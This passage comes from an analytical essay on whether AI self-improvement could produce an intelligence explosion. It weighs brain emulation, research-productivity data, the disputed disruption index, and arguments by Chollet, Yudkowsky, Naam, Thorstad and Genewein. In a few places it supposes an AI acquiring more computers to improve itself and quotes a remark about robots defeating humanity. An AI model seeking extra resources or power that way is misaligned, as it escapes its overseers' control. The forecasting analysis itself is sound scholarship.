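Whole brain emulation aims to copy a brain into a computer so that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

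By their account, an emulation needs three things. Researchers must record the activity of single neurons in a living brain, to set the model's parameters and check its predictions. They must map the wiring of the same brain after death, preferably with labels for the molecules that determine how strong each synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits. Then they must build a model that combines the recordings with the wiring map, and connect it to a real or simulated body. Nobody knows how much biological detail the model has to include. Neuropeptides, hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia may all matter.

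If the first requirement means recording more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once and catching every spike, no laboratory has met it for any animal. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm, both at speeds too slow to follow spikes. Computers are a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern chip could handle the processing for a simplified mouse brain, although the model would need several times that chip's memory.

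The 2025 report concludes that lack of data is now the main barrier to brain emulation. Dead tissue can be imaged over several years, so wiring maps can keep growing to the size of mammalian brains. Neural activity, however, has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and according to the report, recording every neuron in a mammal is likely to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. The report therefore recommends emulating worms, flies and young zebrafish first, and using those animals to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its structure. According to an executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, researchers are getting close to having enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons.

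In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the FlyWire brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the strength of its connections. Also in 2026, researchers at Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, which they plan to train on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

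Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves look right about two of their three routes to human-level software. Neuroscientists are far from a full account of human thought, and the simulated fly, which cannot learn, is a long way from a copied person. Automated research could still speed up both routes in the 19 years left until 2045, but the measured rates of progress don't suggest that either will lead to human-level software by then without it.

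### Whether AI needed the brain

The third route, building intelligence from scratch, went differently. AI systems in late 2026 solve open problems in mathematics, though their builders lacked the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought this route would also need.

AI developers trained language models instead of writing in a theory of memory or reasoning. A language model starts as a large network of artificial neurons whose connection strengths, or weights, are random. The network predicts the next piece of a text. A procedure called backpropagation then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight slightly. This repeats over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems or following instructions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual network design,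 the transformer, as a better way to translate between languages. Even backpropagation probably differs from what brains do. Crick (1989) objected in *The Recent Excitement about Neural Networks* that it would require information to travel backwards along nerve fibres.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that over 70 years, AI researchers who built their own ideas about thinking into their systems had repeatedly lost to those who used general methods and more computation. If he is right, AI could advance faster than the science of the mind because general methods and computation substituted for that science.

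AI developers still do not fully understand the models they build. Anthropic has a team that studies the inner workings of its Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team would shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing better, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

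These researchers can read every weight, record every artificial neuron, delete any part and rerun the same experiment as often as they like. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Even with these advantages, the researchers have not fully explained how artificial networks work. This supports Allen and Greaves's claim that complex systems are hard to understand, but it is strong evidence against their claim that engineers must understand cognition before they can build it.

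One could defend them by saying that their claim was about software able to spark a singularity, and no singularity has happened. Today's systems might still lack some ability that only a science of cognition can supply. But much less of their claim is left to defend than in 2011, because current systems already do part of the AI research that an explosion would depend on.

### What AI took from neuroscience, and what it may still need

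AI did draw on brain science, however. The artificial neuron goes back to a 1943 model of real neurons by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), several of them at the AI company DeepMind, describe later influences in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Studies of the visual cortex shaped part of the layout of the networks that transformed image recognition. DeepMind's game-playing systems learned partly by replaying stored experiences, similar to the way the hippocampus, a brain region, replays recent events during rest. Methods for learning from reward came partly from research on animal conditioning.

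These ideas were useful but broad. An engineer could use the principle of replay without knowing how the hippocampus carries it out, and nothing on the list required a wiring map or a model of a whole brain. Hassabis and colleagues treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a strict requirement. AI needed much less from neuroscience than Allen and Greaves supposed, and much of what it did need was available before they wrote.

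Some researchers think AI will need more from brain science. Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that animals still handle the physical world far better than machines and that studying their brains is the way to catch up. They also point out that a human brain uses only about 20 watts. A child learns language from perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on trillions. People also keep learning throughout life, whereas a standard language model's weights stay fixed after training, and further training on new material can erase old skills. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a partial remedy that protects the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It was inspired by the way synapses in the brain become harder to change.

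If efficient or continual learning depends on new brain science, slow animal experiments could hold back part of AI progress even after machines take over AI research. Nobody has shown that such learning requires new brain science. The gap between brains and machines is reason to expect a lot of room for software to improve, because it shows that better ways of learning exist. It doesn't show that neuroscience is the only way to find them. Automated researchers could test thousands of learning methods on computers without waiting for animal experiments.

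## Evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much harder research gets as a field advances by comparing research effort with results across industries, products and firms. In almost every case, effort had risen many times over while progress had stayed steady or slowed.

### How to measure research productivity

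Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity by dividing progress by effort. They express progress as a percentage growth rate, such as the yearly growth in transistors per chip or in corn yield per acre. For the whole economy, they use growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot attribute to more labour or capital. They measure effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers. A firm that spends $10 million on R&D when such workers earn $100,000 has 100 "effective researchers", even if some of the money went on equipment.

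Economy-wide figures can make ideas seem harder to find when they are not. Suppose an economy makes ten products, each with ten researchers, and every product improves by 2 percent a year. Later it makes twenty products, again with ten researchers each, and every product still improves by 2 percent a year. The number of researchers has doubled and the economy grows no faster, yet ideas are no harder to find for any product. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied individual technologies, where growth in the number of products could not distort the results in this way.

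### The effort behind Moore's law

Computer chips are their clearest example, because the output is so regular. The calculation is short:

1. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so the rate of progress was constant.
2. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at chipmakers and their equipment suppliers rose about 18-fold.
3. A constant rate divided by 18 times the effort means that research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its starting level.
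4. Spread over 43 years, that is a fall of almost 7 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

The exponential progress described by Moore's law has required a growing research workforce. If chipmakers had kept their 1971 workforce, each doubling in transistor count would presumably have taken longer than the one before.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the work, questions that benchmark. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, each researcher in 2014 achieved about 165,000 times as much as one in 1971. Both ways of measuring are valid, but percentage growth is the right measure for the dispute over an intelligence explosion, which is about whether each doubling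 of AI capability will take more or less time than the last.

The same numbers are also somewhat encouraging for people who expect an explosion. Chip density doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density, even though each doubling of density needed more researchers than the last.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

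Research productivity has declined similarly in other fields. If progress slows while effort rises, productivity falls by a larger factor than effort rises, as happened for corn and for the economy as a whole.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting only research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
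| Corn yields, adding research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The estimate for corn depends heavily on which research is counted, as its two rows show. Better seeds and better weedkillers both raise yields, but research spending on the two grew at very different rates. For soybeans and wheat, research productivity falls under either definition of relevant research. For cotton, it falls under the narrow definition but rises slightly under the broad one.

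In medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life patients gained with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight additional years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. These numbers are rougher than those for chips, because people also live longer for reasons that have little to do with recent trials, such as smoking less. Productivity in cancer research had risen until the mid-1980s, before it began to fall.

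Across the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Its research effort grew slightly slower than that, and economic growth slowed. A 2020 follow-up study by Boeing and Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, used the same method in Germany and China and also found declines.

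### Why later discoveries might take more work

The simplest explanation is the fishing-out effect, in which researchers find the easier ideas first. A drug company today has to improve on existing medicines, and a plant breeder starts from varieties that earlier breeders selected for yield.

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) proposed another cause in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Newcomers have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer or specialise, but specialists know less outside their own subject, so they need to work in teams. In US patent records, Jones found that inventors' age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade and the size of their teams by about 17 percent per decade, and that inventors became less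 likely to switch fields. In a second study, he estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began doing important work at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end.

Research teams are still growing. Nature's *Could small-team science be dying out?* (2026) reports that the share of papers with one or two authors is shrinking rapidly in the Nature Index, which tracks leading journals. Larger teams lower measured productivity because each result uses more people's time. They are weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, since teams also grow when equipment gets more expensive or when laboratories list authors more generously.

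Fishing-out would affect automated researchers as it does human ones, because both would face the same shortage of easy ideas. The burden of knowledge would affect them less, because developers could transfer what one AI system had learned to all its copies, so each new researcher would not need years of study.

Part of the decline in research productivity may come from changes in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argued that as research expands, it draws in people who are less well suited to it, which lowers average output even if ideas are no harder to find. On their account, the decline ends once the research share of the workforce stops growing.

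### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Other evidence concerns the kind of discoveries people make. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analyzes 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. It calls a work disruptive if the work makes earlier work obsolete, and consolidating if it builds on earlier work and makes that work more useful.

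Their measure, the CD index, uses citations from the five years after a paper appears. It sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and four cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2) / 12, or 0.33. The index ranges from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because biologists who cited it no longer needed earlier rival models. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham, on calculating how electrons are arranged, scores −0.22, because its readers kept using the theorems it was based on.

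The average fell steeply in every broad field. Between 1945 and 2010 it went from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar fall from 1980. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "use". Park and colleagues doubted that a shortage of easy ideas could explain the decline, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at the same rate. They put more weight on researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

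#### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no recorded references has a B and an R of zero, so if anyone cites it, its score is 1, the maximum. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the data behind the original study. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the study's charts of the distribution, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Older records are more often incomplete, so on this account the falling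 average mostly reflects improvements in record-keeping.

Park and colleagues answered their critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). The critics had used a different database for much of their analysis, and about a fifth of the entries that Park and colleagues could check in it were not research. The entries without references included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in the original database, which had correctly recorded the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also reran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references, and still found a significant decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

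That is a real decline, but far smaller than the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original averages. The model also adjusts for other changes in citation habits, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, much of the original drop seems to come from how scientists cite papers and how databases record those citations.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Their university, VUB in Brussels, says they conclude only that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for thinking science is becoming less groundbreaking, not that it is becoming more so. Curry and Waltman, who study research itself and did not take sides, wrote in *Disruption eruption* (2026) that the exchange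 had not settled the matter. This was partly because a licence prevented Park and colleagues from sharing some of their data.

The disruption index has other problems besides missing references. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) attributes the index's fall to the growth of publishing. As papers multiply and their reference lists lengthen, a later paper that cites a given paper is more likely to cite one of that paper's references too, which lowers the index even if discoveries are as original as ever. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects the measure altogether.

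*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it. Many of the studies use versions of the same index, so they share its weaknesses. A few don't use citations and measure, for example, how closely new car models resemble older ones. The exceptions include a study that found AI papers becoming more disruptive after 2014, though another found AI patents becoming less so.

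Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would be weak evidence that discovery is getting harder. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, so the average could have fallen simply because scientists published many more routine papers. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. The argument that ideas are getting harder to find is stronger without this evidence, because Bloom and colleagues' main examples compare research effort with physical results such as transistors and harvests.

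### The claim that ideas are not getting harder to find

Some economists accept that R&D has grown faster than its results but reject the explanation that new ideas are getting harder to find. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used US Census Bureau records on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's output rises when it does more research. They found that this effect had grown sharply.

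The two results can both be true because they count different things. Ando and colleagues treat a firm's past research as a stock of knowledge that loses value when rivals invent something better. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly gain from the firm's own research | 3% | 8% |
| Yearly loss as rivals make its technology obsolete | 1% | 6% |
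| Net growth | 2% | 2% |
| Gain per unit of research | 3% | 4% |
| Net growth per unit of research | 2% | 1% |

The firm's research productivity has halved by Bloom and colleagues' method, but its research has become a third more effective by Ando and colleagues' method. The second method attributes the firm's failure to grow faster entirely to improvements in its competitors' research. Ando and colleagues conclude that innovations now become obsolete sooner.

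This explains well why firms spend more and more on research, but it is less convincing as a reply about how hard discovery is. A firm that takes customers from a rival gains revenue, but the industry's technology improves only by the difference between the new product and the one it replaced. Forecasts of AI progress depend on that difference. If each new idea quickly replaces a slightly worse one, returns to individual firms can rise while the field needs more research for each step forward.

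Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, make a stronger case. They point out that Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide calculation assumes that growth in ideas turns into growth in output one for one. If regulation or weaker competition slowed growth, research would therefore look less productive than it is. To avoid this problem, they use records of every US firm with employees from 1977 to 2021 to measure separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they patent more.

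Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose. So did the number of heavily cited patents and of breakthrough patents, which makes it less likely that firms were just patenting more trivial ideas. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on R&D later got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it got about 4.8 percent more. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The growth that patents did not account for declined, so Fort and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortage of ideas slowed the economy.

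The evidence from Fort and colleagues weakens the whole-economy case considerably. It weakens the Moore's law case less, because Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly, and regulation or competition can hardly explain an 18-fold rise in effort per doubling. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some ideas, and the ones that firms do not patent could be getting scarcer. If each patent adds a fixed amount to a growing stock of knowledge, a steady number of patents per researcher still means slower percentage growth. Their figures also show diminishing returns at any one time. Even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its R&D would get only about 40 percent more patents.

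### How slowly the research workforce grew

All these records come from periods in which research effort grew gradually, doubling about every 16 years in the US economy and about every ten in chipmaking. Past discoveries accumulated as the number of researchers grew, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Output per researcher may have fallen because later ideas were harder to find, or because more people working at the same time duplicated one another's efforts. This distinction matters little when a workforce doubles once a decade, but if it multiplied a thousandfold in a year, duplication could become severe long before the easy ideas ran out.

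The chip figures show how wide the uncertainty is. If effort grew smoothly from one unit to 18 over 43 years, the total comes to about 250 years of work by the 1971 workforce. A workforce a thousand times as large could do the same amount of work in three months if every additional researcher were as useful as the first and no step had to wait for another. Chipmakers could not have reached the chips of 2014 by the end of 1971, since each generation needed new equipment and new factories. But records of research productivity are not enough to determine whether a thousandfold workforce would have taken two years or twenty.

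## Whether the history of science shows that self-improvement does not explode

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that science is itself a self-improving system and that its history shows such systems do not explode. The core of this argument dates from *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), where he claimed that science turns exponentially growing resources into only linear progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

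### Chollet's argument

Taken together, the two essays make an argument with five steps:

1. Most of humanity's problem-solving ability lies outside individual brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions.
2. People use that ability to improve those same tools, so civilisation has been improving itself for a long time. Science is perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe.
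3. The resources that go into science have grown exponentially.
4. The results have grown roughly linearly.
5. AI systems will join this process as one more tool, so progress will continue much as before.

For the third step, Chollet cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century. For the fourth, he relies mostly on his own judgement. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He also says computers became a million times faster after 1960 while the stock of good algorithms became only a few times better.

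In *François Chollet*, an interview on the AI Podcast, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In his 2017 essay, he adds that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that new scientists have to train for longer in narrower fields.

The 2012 essay also describes a simulation of a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact from 0 to 100 and takes a random amount of effort from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each spends 100 units of effort on the remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder, and that exponential growth in resources only just compensates.

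His numbers don't fit that conclusion. If impact fell by a constant factor, a drop from 801 for the first researcher to 310 for the second would imply about 120 for the third, but the actual figure is 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to what they would be if total impact grew with the square root of total effort (801, 1,133 and 1,387). Under a square-root rule, increasing total effort a hundredfold increases results tenfold. Exponentially growing effort would then produce exponentially growing results, at half the growth rate, until the field ran out of discoveries.

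Chollet next imagines an AI that does AI research. Every discovery speeds up the search for the next one, but each has a smaller impact than the last by a constant factor. The impacts then add up to a finite total, which limits the AI's speed, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. This outcome follows from the assumption of a constant factor, which the simulation does not support. Chollet also grants that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain, and an explosion would need only that early stretch. He presents the model modestly, as something read "on a random blog", and says he chose the random distributions because he had no data.

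### Yudkowsky's reply

The best objection to the comparison with science is that human brains stayed the same while science advanced. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that people gained a great deal from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Scientists used their results to improve tools and teaching, but every new scientist still started from nothing and thought at the same speed as the last. An AI system that improves AI systems changes the researcher too, so Chollet's fifth step does not follow from the other four. This gives the AI loop an additional source of feedback, but the objection does not establish how strong that feedback is.

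Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky tests this in the MIRI reply by imagining AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. Yudkowsky guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster, since their experiments would not speed up with their thinking. Yudkowsky also guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times faster would speed them up at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either number. But if Chollet were right, the faster thinkers would gain almost nothing, which is hard to believe.

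The two men agree more about the historical record. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has progressed linearly, and he blames human bureaucracies. He illustrates how poorly people combine their abilities with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. If bad coordination explains the slow pace of science, AI systems that share information quickly might avoid it. One chess game is weak evidence for that, and large groups of AI agents may have coordination problems of their own.

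Whether progress is linear also depends on what one measures. Chollet claims that no self-improving system can grow exponentially in practice, and Yudkowsky answers that world economic output has grown exponentially. Output is a poor measure of discovery, because it also rises when there are more workers and machines, but its growth is enough to refute Chollet's general claim. The unit matters too, as with Moore's law, where progress looks linear if one counts doublings and exponential if one counts transistors.

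An intelligence explosion depends on how much each year's discoveries add to the capacity for further research. If they double that capacity every year, it grows exponentially, even if each doubling feels like the same amount of progress. Impressions of how profound physics was in 1930 or 1980 are weak evidence of how fast that capacity was growing.

### Naam's square law

The author Ramez Naam made a similar argument with a number attached. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes two of his posts at length. In the first, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team has built an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. That AI, he says, could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The calculation seems to go like this:

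- The team has an intelligence of 1 and its AI has an intelligence of 2.
- A mind of intelligence N has a design difficulty of N².
- An AI of intelligence 2 can manage a design of difficulty 2.
- If N² is 2, then N is about 1.41, which is roughly 70 percent of 2.

The third line contradicts the story. By that rule, a team of intelligence 1 could manage only a difficulty of 1, so it could not have built a mind of intelligence 2, which requires a difficulty of 4. If the team did manage a difficulty of 4, an AI twice as able should manage 8, and its successor would have an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, which is 41 percent higher than its designer's. Gwern's simpler objection is that any AI can produce a successor 100 percent as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

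In his second post, Naam fixes the scale by assuming that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A reader of his blog charted the resulting growth at various levels of difficulty, and it levelled off in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than intelligence. The table shows several cases calculated under the same assumption, with every designer spending the same amount of time.

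| Design difficulty | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| N to the power 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2,048 |
| N to the power 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Naam is right that growth converges whenever the exponent is above 1. But the limit could be four times or two thousand times the intelligence of the original team, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured. Naam takes his exponent of 2 from computational chemistry, where the computing time of the fastest methods rises with the square of the size of the system. Nothing shows that the difficulty of designing minds rises at the same rate.

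The ceilings also depend on every machine starting its design from scratch. If each machine instead inherits the work already done and only has to do the extra work for the improvement, intelligence under the square law goes from 2 to 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and keeps rising by nearly 2 per round with no ceiling. That is still much slower than exponential growth, so a square law would prevent an explosion if each generation had a single designer and a fixed amount of time.

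Gwern disputes the assumption that the amount of work is fixed. Naam's curves can also be read as showing that each doubling of intelligence requires more computation than the last, and an able AI might meet that requirement by obtaining more computers. Gwern adds that growth need not go on forever, because a process that stops well above human intelligence would still transform the world. This is a good reply to Naam's claim that runaway growth is impossible, but it is less useful for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays roughly fixed. The additional research labour would then have to come from running AI systems more efficiently, so it would depend on how quickly those systems found ways to do that.

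### The argument from computational hardness

Naam also suggests that designing intelligence might be exponentially difficult, like finding the shortest route through a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem) or simulating quantum systems. In Gwern's reconstruction of the full argument, most problems an intelligent agent faces get drastically harder as they grow, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can. The conclusion is that the best agent gains only slightly more from its intelligence, and that the long-term effects of superhuman AI are small.

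The theory behind this concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether a computer can also find the solutions quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. A standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, in which the computer must set variables to true or false to satisfy many conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is a stronger claim than that 3-SAT can't be solved quickly.

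In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted that hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation, found by its model Claude, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists both results, which it calls candidate refutations, as examples of what expensive AI runs can already do. The time needed to solve 3-SAT therefore grows more slowly with the size of the problem than the hypothesis held, though perhaps still fast enough to make large cases impractical. Many arguments that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish their conclusions.

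The argument fails even if P and NP are different, because the theory covers exact solutions in the worst case. Gwern notes that people have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and that by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible. The difficulty of these problems also limits people, so it cannot show that machines will be no better than people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not a quick solution to every such problem. AI research looks for designs that work better than the current ones, and nobody has shown that this requires exact solutions to such problems.

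### Thorstad's case against proportional returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a more careful version of the argument from diminishing returns. He challenges Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers formulated it in 2012 as the rule that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed.

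Chalmers's main support for the premise was the example of Alan Turing and the computer. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is not evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence did not bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design them.

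Thorstad's main reason for expecting returns to fall is the fishing-out effect. He adds drug approvals to the evidence from chips and crops. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He grants that machines would cope better with the burden of knowledge, but calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents". He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow self-improvement.

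Thorstad's other main argument is that performance lags behind computing power. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power came with only linear gains in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

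These results depend on the unit of measurement as much as Chollet's do. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Computing power was also not the only source of progress. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which ran on about a fifth of the computing power and had a rating about 500 points higher.

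The strongest answer to Thorstad is that research effort may grow faster than the difficulty does. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research effort produces, and that AI systems could still have advantages that people lack. In an intelligence explosion, the effort would not be fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the available data that the feedback from better AI to more research could overcome diminishing returns. Chalmers stated the proportionality thesis with the word "always", and that version may well be false, but the thesis could still hold for long enough to matter.

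Thorstad can reply that "could" is not enough, because in his view anyone who predicts such extraordinary growth has to supply correspondingly strong evidence. He is right about the forecasts he has in mind, in which growth continues until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Predicting a burst that compressed a few years of progress into a few months would require far less evidence. Thorstad accepts that a new technology such as brain emulation might improve rapidly at first, and doubts only that the improvement would last.

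### Whether harder research is more than a minor friction

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect AI research to get harder as the field matures, as other fields have. But they weigh this against how fast a company could add artificial researchers, and judge that it would be "perhaps only a minor friction", provided that AI systems become useful researchers before progress stops.

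The argument starts from Bloom and colleagues' finding that the number of researchers behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. Training that many people took decades. A company with artificial researchers could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Even without such a sudden increase, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so within a little over a year there would be enough to run 18 times as many researchers. Genewein and colleagues note that this accounts only for the researchers' thinking, and that they would still have to run experiments.

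The comparison makes the friction look smaller than it would be, because research gets harder as discoveries accumulate. If progress ran 40 times faster, research would become as much harder in about one year as it did for chipmakers over 43. The workforce would then have to grow roughly 18-fold every year to keep up. Better chips and greater spending also account for most of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Software contributes a factor of about three, and at that rate an 18-fold increase would take more than two and a half years. The judgement is therefore reasonable for a modest speed-up, or for a company that keeps adding hardware, but much less secure for a software intelligence explosion, where rising difficulty could be a serious obstacle.

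### The return on each round of improvement

All these arguments depend on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Yudkowsky calls the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. Small differences in this return have very large effects. In Chalmers's example, the first machine is 10 percent better than its maker. The table extends this example to cases where the later gains shrink at different rates.

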